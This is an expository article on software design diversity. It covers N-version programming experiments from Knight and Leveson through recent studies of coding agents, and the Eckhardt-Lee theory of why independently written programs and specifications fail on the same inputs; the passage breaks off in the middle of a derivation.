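# Independent authors for one specification: what cross-checking catches and why errors coincide

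## Specifications, authoring errors and the idea of writing one twice

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do. Some specifications are written in ordinary prose, and others in a formal language, where each expression has one exact mathematical meaning that software can reason about. Either kind can contain an authoring error, which is a difference between its content and what its author or client intended. Proofs and tests rarely expose authoring errors, because engineers use the specification itself to judge whether the system is right.

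One proposed remedy is to have two or more people or teams write the same requirement separately and then compare the results. If their mistakes differ, the comparison will at least show that something is wrong. The proposal grew out of N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program. It shares that technique's main weakness, which is that people who work separately still make some of the same mistakes.

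### From intent to program

For example, the owner of a factory robot arm might want to be sure that it never hits anyone. This intent is not yet written down. A safety engineer puts it into a sentence: "When a person enters the zone, the arm stops until the zone is clear." A logic specialist translates the sentence into a formula, the formal specification. A programmer then writes the controller that moves the arm.

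People can make mistakes at every step. If the programmer misreads the formula, the program won't match the specification, which is an ordinary bug. Authoring errors happen earlier. The engineer may leave out something that the owner took for granted, or the specialist may write a formula that doesn't mean the same thing as the sentence. A logician who has the sentence has a fair chance of catching a bad formula, but probably doesn't know what the owner took for granted.

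The standard vocabulary of the field has a place for this. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a system's function as what people intend the system to do, and the functional specification as a description of that function. On their account a service can fail because it does not comply with the specification, or because the specification did not describe the function adequately. So a controller that follows a bad specification to the letter has still failed. (Their word for the underlying mistake would be "fault". They keep "error" for a wrong state of the running system, and a fault can lie dormant for years before some situation activates it.)

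### Why verification cannot see an authoring error

Verifying a program means establishing that it meets its specification. A trace is one possible history of the system, written as a sequence of states. Let S be the set of traces that the specification allows, P the set that the program can produce, and I the set that the client would accept. A correctness proof establishes that P lies inside S, but the client cares whether P lies inside I. The proof guarantees this only if S lies inside I, and no tool can check that, because I exists only as somebody's intent. Writing I down would just produce another specification, open to the same doubt.

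S can differ from I by being too strict or too lax. A specification that is too strict forbids some history that the client would have accepted. Such mistakes tend to be found, because sooner or later the verifier rejects a controller that everyone considers good and somebody investigates. If the specification is too lax, it allows a history that the client would find unacceptable. Nothing draws attention to this mistake because the proof still succeeds, possibly with less effort than the right specification would have required.

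Testing has the same limit whenever the tester works out the expected results from the specification. Someone who watches the arm move can find an authoring error by comparing the system with the intent, but only in the situations that happen to come up. Software can also flag a few crude slips without reference to the intent, such as a formula that no trace could satisfy, but most wrong formulas are sensible requirements that differ from the one the client had in mind.

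Synthesis tools construct a controller directly from a formula, so there is no programmer who might notice an error in it. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues point out in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* that synthesis from a well-formed but incorrect formula yields a system that "behaves as specified", whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour.

A recent case from mathematics shows the two questions handled separately. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), followed a day later and lists four criteria. Machines could check three of them: the library compiles, its final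 theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib (Lean's shared library of mathematics), and the proof is valid. The fourth was that Mathlib's formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. The other three checks could all have passed even if the statement had been subtly wrong. A requirement for a robot arm is harder to vet this way, because the arm's owner has usually explained it only once, in a meeting, whereas number theorists have had a century and a half to agree on what the hypothesis means.

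### Redundancy, first in hardware and then in software

The idea that separate workers can check one another predates electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", by which he meant people, and thought the check was stronger if they used different methods. Three years later, Babbage proposed arranging a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways, with a separate set of cards for each, and trusting the answer if the results agreed. Both schemes guard against slips in carrying out a calculation, but if the formula is wrong for the problem, everyone will get the same wrong answer.

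Engineers gave the idea a mathematical form in hardware. The starting point was von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures at the California Institute of Technology. Ten years later Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the arrangement that became the model for software. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voting circuit passes on whatever answer at least two of them give. Let R be the probability that one module works for the whole period of use, and suppose the voting circuit never fails. All three modules work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The trio gives the right answer in either case, so its reliability is the sum:

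3R² − 2R³

For a module with R = 0.99, this comes to about 0.9997, which reduces failures from one in a hundred to three in ten thousand. At R = 0.5 the trio is no better than a single module, and below that it is worse. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing an unreliable computer into many small, reliable modules and triplicating each one. Splitting a machine into 60 parts and triplicating them raises its chance of lasting through its task from 37 percent to 95 percent.

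All of this arithmetic multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the modules fail independently. Lyons and Vanderkulk state this as an assumption. It is reasonable for components that wear out at random, but it can be false even for hardware. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

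Software faults are design mistakes, not the result of wear, and a copy of a program contains every mistake in the original. A vote among three copies would therefore be unanimous even when the answer was wrong, so redundancy in software requires separately built programs. Algirdas Avizienis began work on a process for this at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". Within two years it had become N-version programming, which Avizienis and Liming Chen described in papers published in 1977 and 1978. They defined it as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification. The method rested on what they called a "fundamental conjecture" that programmers who work independently will be much less likely to put identical faults into two or more versions.

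In the mature form that Avizienis describes, the programming teams may not talk to each other. A coordinating team prepares the specification, answers questions in writing, and keeps a record of every exchange. If two versions turn out to have related faults, investigators can search that record for the "fault leak", which might be a casual conversation or a flaw in a manual that both teams used. When the versions run, a supervising program gives each the same input and compares their outputs at points set by the specification, allowing for rounding differences. With three versions, two can outvote one that goes wrong, but with only two, the comparison can only reveal a disagreement, and the system then needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe pairs in service. On the Airbus A310, if the two programs controlling the slats and flaps differed by more than a set threshold, the system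 disconnected and the crew had to use backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

One advantage of voting over recovery blocks, the main alternative at the time, is that no one has to know in advance what a right answer looks like. In the recovery-block scheme, which Brian Randell's group developed at Newcastle, one program runs first and an acceptance test checks its output. If the output fails, the system restores its earlier state and tries another program. Someone has to write a new acceptance test for each application. Voting doesn't need such a test, but without one it offers no protection when most of the versions are wrong in the same way.

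### Many programs or many specifications

By definition, N-version programming starts from one specification, so an error made in writing it reaches every team. To catch such an error, several authors need to start from the same intent and each write a specification. A project can have many redundant programs and no redundant specifications, or the reverse. The Riemann hypothesis certificate, for example, relied on a single text of the statement, Mathlib's, although the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several checkers, some of them third-party programs in different programming languages, and used two independent tools to compare the theorem with that statement.

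The pioneers saw that independent work could begin with the specification. Avizienis calls the use of two or more specifications from one set of user requirements the "limiting case" of diversity. He expected specifications to become more dependable if people wrote two independently, in two formal languages, and tested each against the other. By 1990 there was little experience to support this forecast. C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had tried something similar. According to Knight and Leveson, they had two independent specifications written in a formal language, checked mathematically that the two were consistent, and repaired the faults this revealed before any programming began. John Kelly and Avizienis ran an experiment with three specifications, one in English, one in a semi-formal design language and one in the algebraic language OBJ. But the same person wrote all three, so Knight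 and Leveson judged their independence to be "syntactic only".

Such attempts were exceptions. Seven of the nine diversity experiments that Bishop (1995) tabulates in *Review of Software Design Diversity* used a single specification. Most of what researchers know about separate authors therefore concerns people writing programs, and applying it to people writing specifications needs further argument. The work also cannot be divided from the very start because, as Knight and Leveson note, versions meant to do the same job must share some statement of requirements. Even authors who never meet will have read or heard the same words from the client.

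### Five operators and three authors

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about how a system's states follow one another in time. It is a convenient place to watch separate authors at work, because its formulas are short and a small change in one can alter its meaning a good deal. An LTL formula describes an infinite trace. In each state of the trace, certain basic statements are true or false. For the robot arm three are enough: *person* (someone is in the zone), *stop* (the arm is standing still) and *clear* (the zone is empty). Operators then connect one moment with others:

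- G x, "always": x holds now and in every later state.
- F x, "eventually": x holds now or in some later state.
- X x, "next": x holds in the next state.
- x U y, "until": y holds now or at some later state, and x holds in every state before that one.
- x W y, "weak until": x holds in every state before y first holds, or for ever if y never does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first state. As usual in logic, "p implies q" is false only where p is true and q is false.

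Suppose three authors each formalize the safety engineer's sentence, "when a person enters the zone, the arm stops until the zone is clear", without consulting one another.

- Author A writes `G(person implies (stop U clear))`.
- Author B writes `G(person implies (stop W clear))`.
- Author C writes `person implies (stop U clear)`.

A and B have chosen different forms of "until", and C has left out the G. All three formulas are well formed, and each could pass at a glance for a translation of the sentence. An uneventful day at the factory satisfies all three. The arm is working in an empty zone, and it stops at once when someone walks in. It stays still while the visitor is there and starts again after the visitor leaves, and nobody else comes. To learn whether the formulas ever differ, someone has to look for a less ordinary history that satisfies some of them but not others, and there are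 tools that do this automatically.

In a real installation, a sensor would supply the values of *person* and *clear*. None of the three authors specified what the arm should do if that sensor fails, and neither did the safety engineer.

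## Do separately written programs fail independently?

For almost ten years after Avizienis and Chen proposed their conjecture, nobody ran a test that could have refuted it. Some experimenters ran two versions on the same inputs and assumed the output was right whenever the two agreed, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions contained. Others found common faults (the same or a very similar mistake in more than one version) but had not designed their experiments to measure the effect.

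The conjecture that identical faults would be much less likely was also vague. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the more precise claim that the versions fail independently in the statistical sense. Two versions fail independently if the failure of one on some input does not change the chance that the other fails on it. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances, as in the arithmetic of triple redundancy.

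### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, the same specification, and each wrote a Pascal program from it. The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and decides whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the answers using tables supplied with the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, one of which is the launch decision.

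The students could use any reference books they liked but could not discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. There were few such questions, because an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same task and the specification had since been corrected. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the same fault from all of them.

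They then ran every program on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had survived several million tests in the earlier experiment. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. At one event every ten minutes, a million would amount to about twenty years of service.

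Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under one percent of the total. Together they had 18,962 failures, an average of about 700 each.

The expected number of coincident failures follows from these counts. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If they were independent, the number of inputs on which both failed would be about

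1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.3

The actual number was 323, so version 20 failed on every input that defeated version 8. Adding up the products for all 351 pairs, with a small correction for inputs that would defeat three or more versions, gives an expected total of between 126 and 127 inputs with a coincident failure. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255:

| Versions failing together | Inputs |
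|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The lower rows are more striking. If the versions failed independently, we would expect three or more to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

To rule out chance, Knight and Leveson calculated z, the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. The standard deviation here is roughly the square root of 126, a little over 11, and z came to 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. Shared teaching does not explain the result either, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis turned up in programs from both universities. (The calculation does treat all inputs as equally hard. They aren't, and that alone is enough to produce coincidences.)

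### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The single-version faults they describe look like slips. In one program, for instance, a function call used `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests. The shared faults tended to be more obscure, and two of them concerned angles.

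Some of the 15 conditions require the program to compare two angles. Four programmers compared their cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this works, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the computer keeps a limited number of digits, and the specification limited the precision of comparisons further. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine hardly changes. Angles of 179.90 and 179.91 degrees differ in their fifth digit, while their cosines, about −0.99999848 and −0.99999877, have the same first six decimal places. In such cases the four programs treated different angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made two versions fail on the same input only eight times.

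The other common fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by choosing one point as the vertex and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the vertex is at one end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One affected version failed 231 times and another 37 times, because their surrounding algorithms differed, but the first failed whenever the second did.

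Knight and Leveson attributed the first fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second to an incomplete analysis of cases, rather than to the specification. When they asked the programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". That fits one of their explanations, that different people make the same mistakes on certain parts of a problem. Another is that compilers and tests remove the mistakes unique to one program, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults are common to several programs.

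### How much a comparison would still have caught

Redundancy still helps when versions don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson pointed out. On average, a version in their experiment failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and two of the 27 versions picked at random both failed on 13. So when one version in a pair is wrong, the other is right about 98 percent of the time, and comparing their results exposes the failure. If the versions had failed independently, this figure would have been 99.95 percent.

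The shortfall is larger for a majority vote among three versions. On average, the vote is wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, which is 19 times better than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would be wrong on about one input in a million, or some 640 times better than a single version.

No input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. Comparing all of them would therefore have revealed a disagreement at every failure, and the majority would always have been right. This holds only where the gold program was right. A mistake shared by all 28 programs would have gone undetected, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged, although it could only have strengthened their case against independence.

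### The dispute with Avizienis and his former students

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that N-version programming is a disciplined process, and that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". In a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six two-person teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. They worked on salary for twelve weeks in the summer and followed strict rules on communication. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Avizienis and Lyu took this as a sign that good practice keeps common faults rare.

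Knight and Leveson answered these charges in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that all the university experiments had used students, and they saw no reason why a salary or a summer timetable would change which mistakes people made. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but the failures of that participant's program were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none. The experiment's isolation rules were the same as UCLA's, and some of its programmers also lived 3,000 miles apart.

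Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 cases unacceptable for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases only checked whether a version was fit for the experiment. The average failure rate of 0.0007 supported them. The rate had been 0.27 in Kelly's earlier experiment at UCLA, although they conceded that Kelly might have chosen harder test cases. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

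Avizienis and Lyu criticized the launch interceptor specification for being only six pages long. Their own UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and described a larger problem. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it stated only what the program should do, while the UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and the intermediate values that the voter would compare. In Knight and Leveson's view, this had made the six UCLA designs practically identical. A project that wants to vote on intermediate results has to accept less diverse designs.

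They also objected to counting identical faults at all. A voter compares outputs, and two programs with unrelated faults in different places can still fail on the same input. Many of the 27 programs had done so. Nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because the critics had no measurements of independence to contradict it. Neither side had run the controlled comparison that could settle whether a stricter process would reduce coincident failures. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result was conditional on one application, and their programs were only a few hundred lines long.

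The exact size of the effect mattered because some users hoped for very high reliability. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of airliner systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours of operation. A vote among independent versions could reach that figure in theory, but testing cannot confirm it. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level, and that the arguments for independence were too weak to treat it as an axiom.

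### The NASA programs and their successors in Hong Kong

By then NASA had sponsored a larger experiment with a more elaborate process. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), including Knight and Kelly, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers at four universities had developed and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four triangular faces of a half-octahedron. Some of the sensors may fail, and the program has to identify them and continue without them.

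The versions went through acceptance and certification tests and then more than 900,000 simulated uses. Thirteen of the 20 failed at least once, and up to eight failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson pointed out in their reply that the group rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. They also gave average failure rates of 0.006 for a single version and 0.0002 for a vote of three, a thirtyfold improvement.

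System testing had already removed many faults by that stage. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that testers found 61 distinct faults in the 20 programs. Fewer than 12 percent of these were correlated, but shared faults appeared in as many as 14 versions. Most were trivial, and proper testing would easily catch them.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, looked for the misconception behind each of the harder faults that survived. To find a bad sensor, the program makes six comparisons, one for each pair of the four faces. If one face is bad, the three comparisons that involve it should fail, but sometimes a comparison between two good faces fails as well. Five versions from three universities mishandled this case, generally because their programmers assumed that it could never happen, but they went wrong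 in different ways. One version declared the whole system failed whenever four comparisons failed, while another gave a wrong answer in only three of the 15 possible combinations. Two programs can therefore share a misconception and still disagree on many inputs, and an investigator who followed up those disagreements would find it.

The most favourable results for N-version programming come from a repetition of this task in 2002. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk describe how 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the program in C from an edition of the NASA specification whose early faults had been corrected. After acceptance testing, the researchers ran each version on 100,000 random cases. Thirty versions never failed. The other four had 4,731 failures between them, with 57 coincident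 failures, and no case caused more than two versions to fail.

The joint failures of individual pairs of versions are evidence against the original conjecture of independence. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with about eight expected under independence, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with 17 expected. These two departures cancel out, so the total of 57 coincidences is close to the roughly 63 expected from the four versions' failure counts. With only four failing versions, the total could easily have been higher or lower.

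Cai and colleagues estimate that a three-version vote improves on a single version by a factor of 900 to 20,000, which is too high. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible triples, as though each failing pair belonged to one triple, but each pair belongs to 32. Directly counting the majority votes that would have failed gives a factor of about 460, which is still far better than in the earlier experiments. Cai and colleagues credit the better result to the stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure. That is plausible, but the language, team size, country and decade had also changed, so there is no way to tell which change mattered.

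Some of the same mistakes appeared in both projects. The specification told programmers to keep only 12 bits of each sensor reading. Eleven NASA teams failed to do this in the 1980s, and four Hong Kong teams failed in 2002. In both projects the most frequent common faults were in the display module, one of the simplest parts of the program. Testing caught these faults before the operational runs, but they show that two groups can make the same mistakes when they share only the specification and the task.

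### The same experiment with coding agents

The high cost of writing several versions confined N-version programming to a few critical systems. AI has removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs on their own. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 69 combinations of agent software, underlying model and programming language. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the languages were Python, Rust and Pascal.

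Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of them never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex agent. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 such coincidences would be expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). One very poor program accounts for most of the expected coincidences, which makes the result look milder than the one with human programmers. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often have coincided with those of other programs by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 coincidences, compared with about three expected under independence.

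Most of the trouble came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no obtuse angle, but they can differ greatly when the points lie almost on a line. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would therefore wrongly return "no" when testing whether they fit inside a circle of radius 6.

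The circumcircle fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The fault looks like a mistake in geometry, as the common faults of 1986 did. Ron and colleagues also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles at limited precision, but this affected fewer programs.

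They then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, since any two of them in a group would outvote the third member. If so, someone checking one of these 18 programs against another picked at random would have had a 36 percent chance of picking one with the same fault, and comparing the two would have shown nothing wrong on those inputs.

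The table compares the gain from voting in the four experiments. The last column is calculated from the failure rates of the individual versions, which are not available in enough detail for the NASA programs.

| Experiment | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, vote of three | Improvement | Improvement if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | 19 times | about 640 times |
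| Eckhardt and colleagues | about 6,000 | about 200 | 30 times | not available |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,391 | 3 | 460 times | about 410 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 3 times | about 1,300 times |

Voting helped on average every time, but the quality of the individual versions did not predict how much. The coding agents had the lowest average failure rate of the four groups and gained the least from voting.

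### Many problems instead of one

All of these experiments used one of two programming tasks, so their results could depend heavily on the choice of task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models attempt 224 programming contest problems several times each, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, and discarded any program that could not pass three basic tests.

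The benefit of voting can be scored on a scale where 0 means no gain over a single program and 1 means the full gain expected if programs failed independently. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44, so adding two more programs barely helped. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the score fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Mixing programming languages made less difference than mixing models, and changing the prompt made hardly any.

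Failures were more closely correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated a z score for shared failures, which averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise is an artefact, because z grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. As ordinary correlation coefficients, the two averages are roughly 0.7 and 0.8. The difference is modest, but a higher correlation makes a second version less useful for catching failures in unusual situations.

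They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of these came from the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Counting coincident failures would have made these programs look more diverse than they were.

No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests, and the best pairing reached 97 percent. The study left out the largest models of its time, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current ones. Still, someone with a fixed budget may get more from one strong author than from a vote that includes weaker ones. In the launch interceptor results, likewise, a single Codex program would have done as well as any group of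 three.

### Pairing human programs with AI programs

If AI models share habits, a human-written program might be a better check on a model's program than one written by another model. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using three small mathematical tasks from an online programming site. After filtering, each task had between 935 and 15,295 human programs, all written before AI models were in common use. Fourteen models supplied thousands more for each task.

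Almeida and colleagues counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same test. This assumes there is a way to tell which program is right when they differ. The count also works for studying detection, because comparing two programs can miss a failure only if both are wrong. To measure the benefit of pairing, they divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. If failures were independent, programs that each fail once in 100,000 tests would form pairs that fail 100,000 times less often.

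In one task, programs had to determine whether the factorial of one number is divisible by another. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, pairs of human programs were 212 times better than single programs, pairs of AI programs 119 times better, and mixed pairs 407 times better, against 100,000 times under independence. Another task is based on the "3n+1" sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd n by 3n+1. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the ratios for this task were 168 for human pairs, 3,345 for AI pairs and 6,342 for mixed pairs, against 10,000 under independence. In some groups of programs for this task, mixed pairs did better than independence, which means that AI programs were less likely than usual to fail where human programs failed.

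The largest ratios deserve little trust. Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by discarding the least reliable programs until nearly all the remaining ones were perfect, so one or two faults can determine the result. They call one ratio of 2.9 million deceptive. It came from pairing human programs with those of weaker AI models, and the human programs accounted for almost all of the pairs' reliability.

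The difference between human and AI programs on the 3n+1 task also seems to come from the order of the inputs. The program receives two whole numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. The 5,000 tests paired every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of these tests, human programs failed about 43 percent of the time, while programs from the commercial models failed only about 2.5 percent of the time. That is exactly the number of tests in which the first number is larger than the second, so many of the human programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first.

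## Why mistakes coincide: the mathematics of uneven difficulty

The people who wrote the 3n+1 programs worked alone, yet many of their programs failed on the same tests. This can happen without copying, because some inputs are easier to get wrong than others. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA turned that observation into a theorem. If difficulty varies at all between inputs, programs written by people who never communicate will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

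### The Eckhardt and Lee model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs people might write for a given specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x. If 30 out of every 100 programmers would get x wrong, θ(x) is 0.3.

Inputs also arrive at random, some more often than others. Let E[ ] stand for an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs in use. The derivation is short:

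1. One program fails on a random input with probability E[θ].
2. On a particular input x, two programs drawn independently both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore E[θ²]. The variance of θ, Var(θ), is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would give only E[θ]². A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought such a constant θ unlikely in most applications.

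Two programs can fail independently on every input and still not fail independently overall. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with a pair of similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give. Seeing one coin land tails makes the 0.6 condition a little more likely, and therefore tails on the other coin too. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail.

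Hughes, an engineer, seems to have independently arrived at a similar model for hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates it with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other may fail too. In the extreme case, every pump fails in 10 percent of environments and works in the rest, so a second pump adds nothing. If a single pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is between p² and p.

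### A worked example

Suppose 99 percent of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and the other 1 percent are hard, with θ = 0.3. Then

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

E[θ]² ≈ 0.000016

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.000901

Two programs fail together on about 901 inputs in a million, compared with 16 if their failures were independent. Bishop calls the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence the dependency factor, D. It is 1 for independent failures and about 57 here. For Knight and Leveson's programs, D is about 26 when the expected rate is the square of their average failure rate. When one program fails in this example, there is a 75 percent chance that the input was hard and a 23 percent chance that the other program fails too. Comparing the two would therefore expose 77 percent of failures, rather than the 99.6 percent expected if failures were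 independent.

Improving on the easy inputs hardly helps. If programmers never failed on those, two programs would still fail together on 900 inputs in a million, and D would rise to 100. More generally, if all failures fall on a fraction q of the inputs and those inputs are equally hard, then D = 1/q, however hard they are. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008) examined more than 2.5 million programs from an online programming site. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, while pairs of reliable programs were on average only about a hundred times better than single ones. This may be because programmers who have removed their ordinary mistakes are left with mistakes on the few inputs that are hard for everyone.

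All these figures are averages over the pairs that might have been drawn. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, construct a tiny example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which D is about 110. Yet two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, while others have no failing input in common, so a project that drew one of those pairs would never see a joint failure. A project also cannot work out its own θ, since that would take many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how far the failures of a particular system depend on each other, rather than assume a value.

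### More versions and majority votes

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that adding versions makes the majority more likely to be right on an input where fewer than half of all programmers would fail, and more likely to be wrong where more than half would, because a large sample tends to resemble the population it came from. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which θ is above 0.5 (plus half the share on which it is exactly 0.5). If there are such inputs, adding versions will not bring failures to zero, and beyond some point it can make the vote less reliable. In one of their examples, the vote is most reliable with seven versions and gets slightly worse after that.

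Even without such inputs, adding versions reduces failures more slowly than independence suggests. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of difficulty in which no input defeats more than 10 percent of programmers and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 uses. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with this distribution it takes seventeen. These numbers are only an illustration, because Eckhardt and Lee had little data from which to choose a realistic distribution.

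### Two methods with different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, perhaps a different language or a different way of testing, there are two difficulty functions. The same derivation gives

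P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

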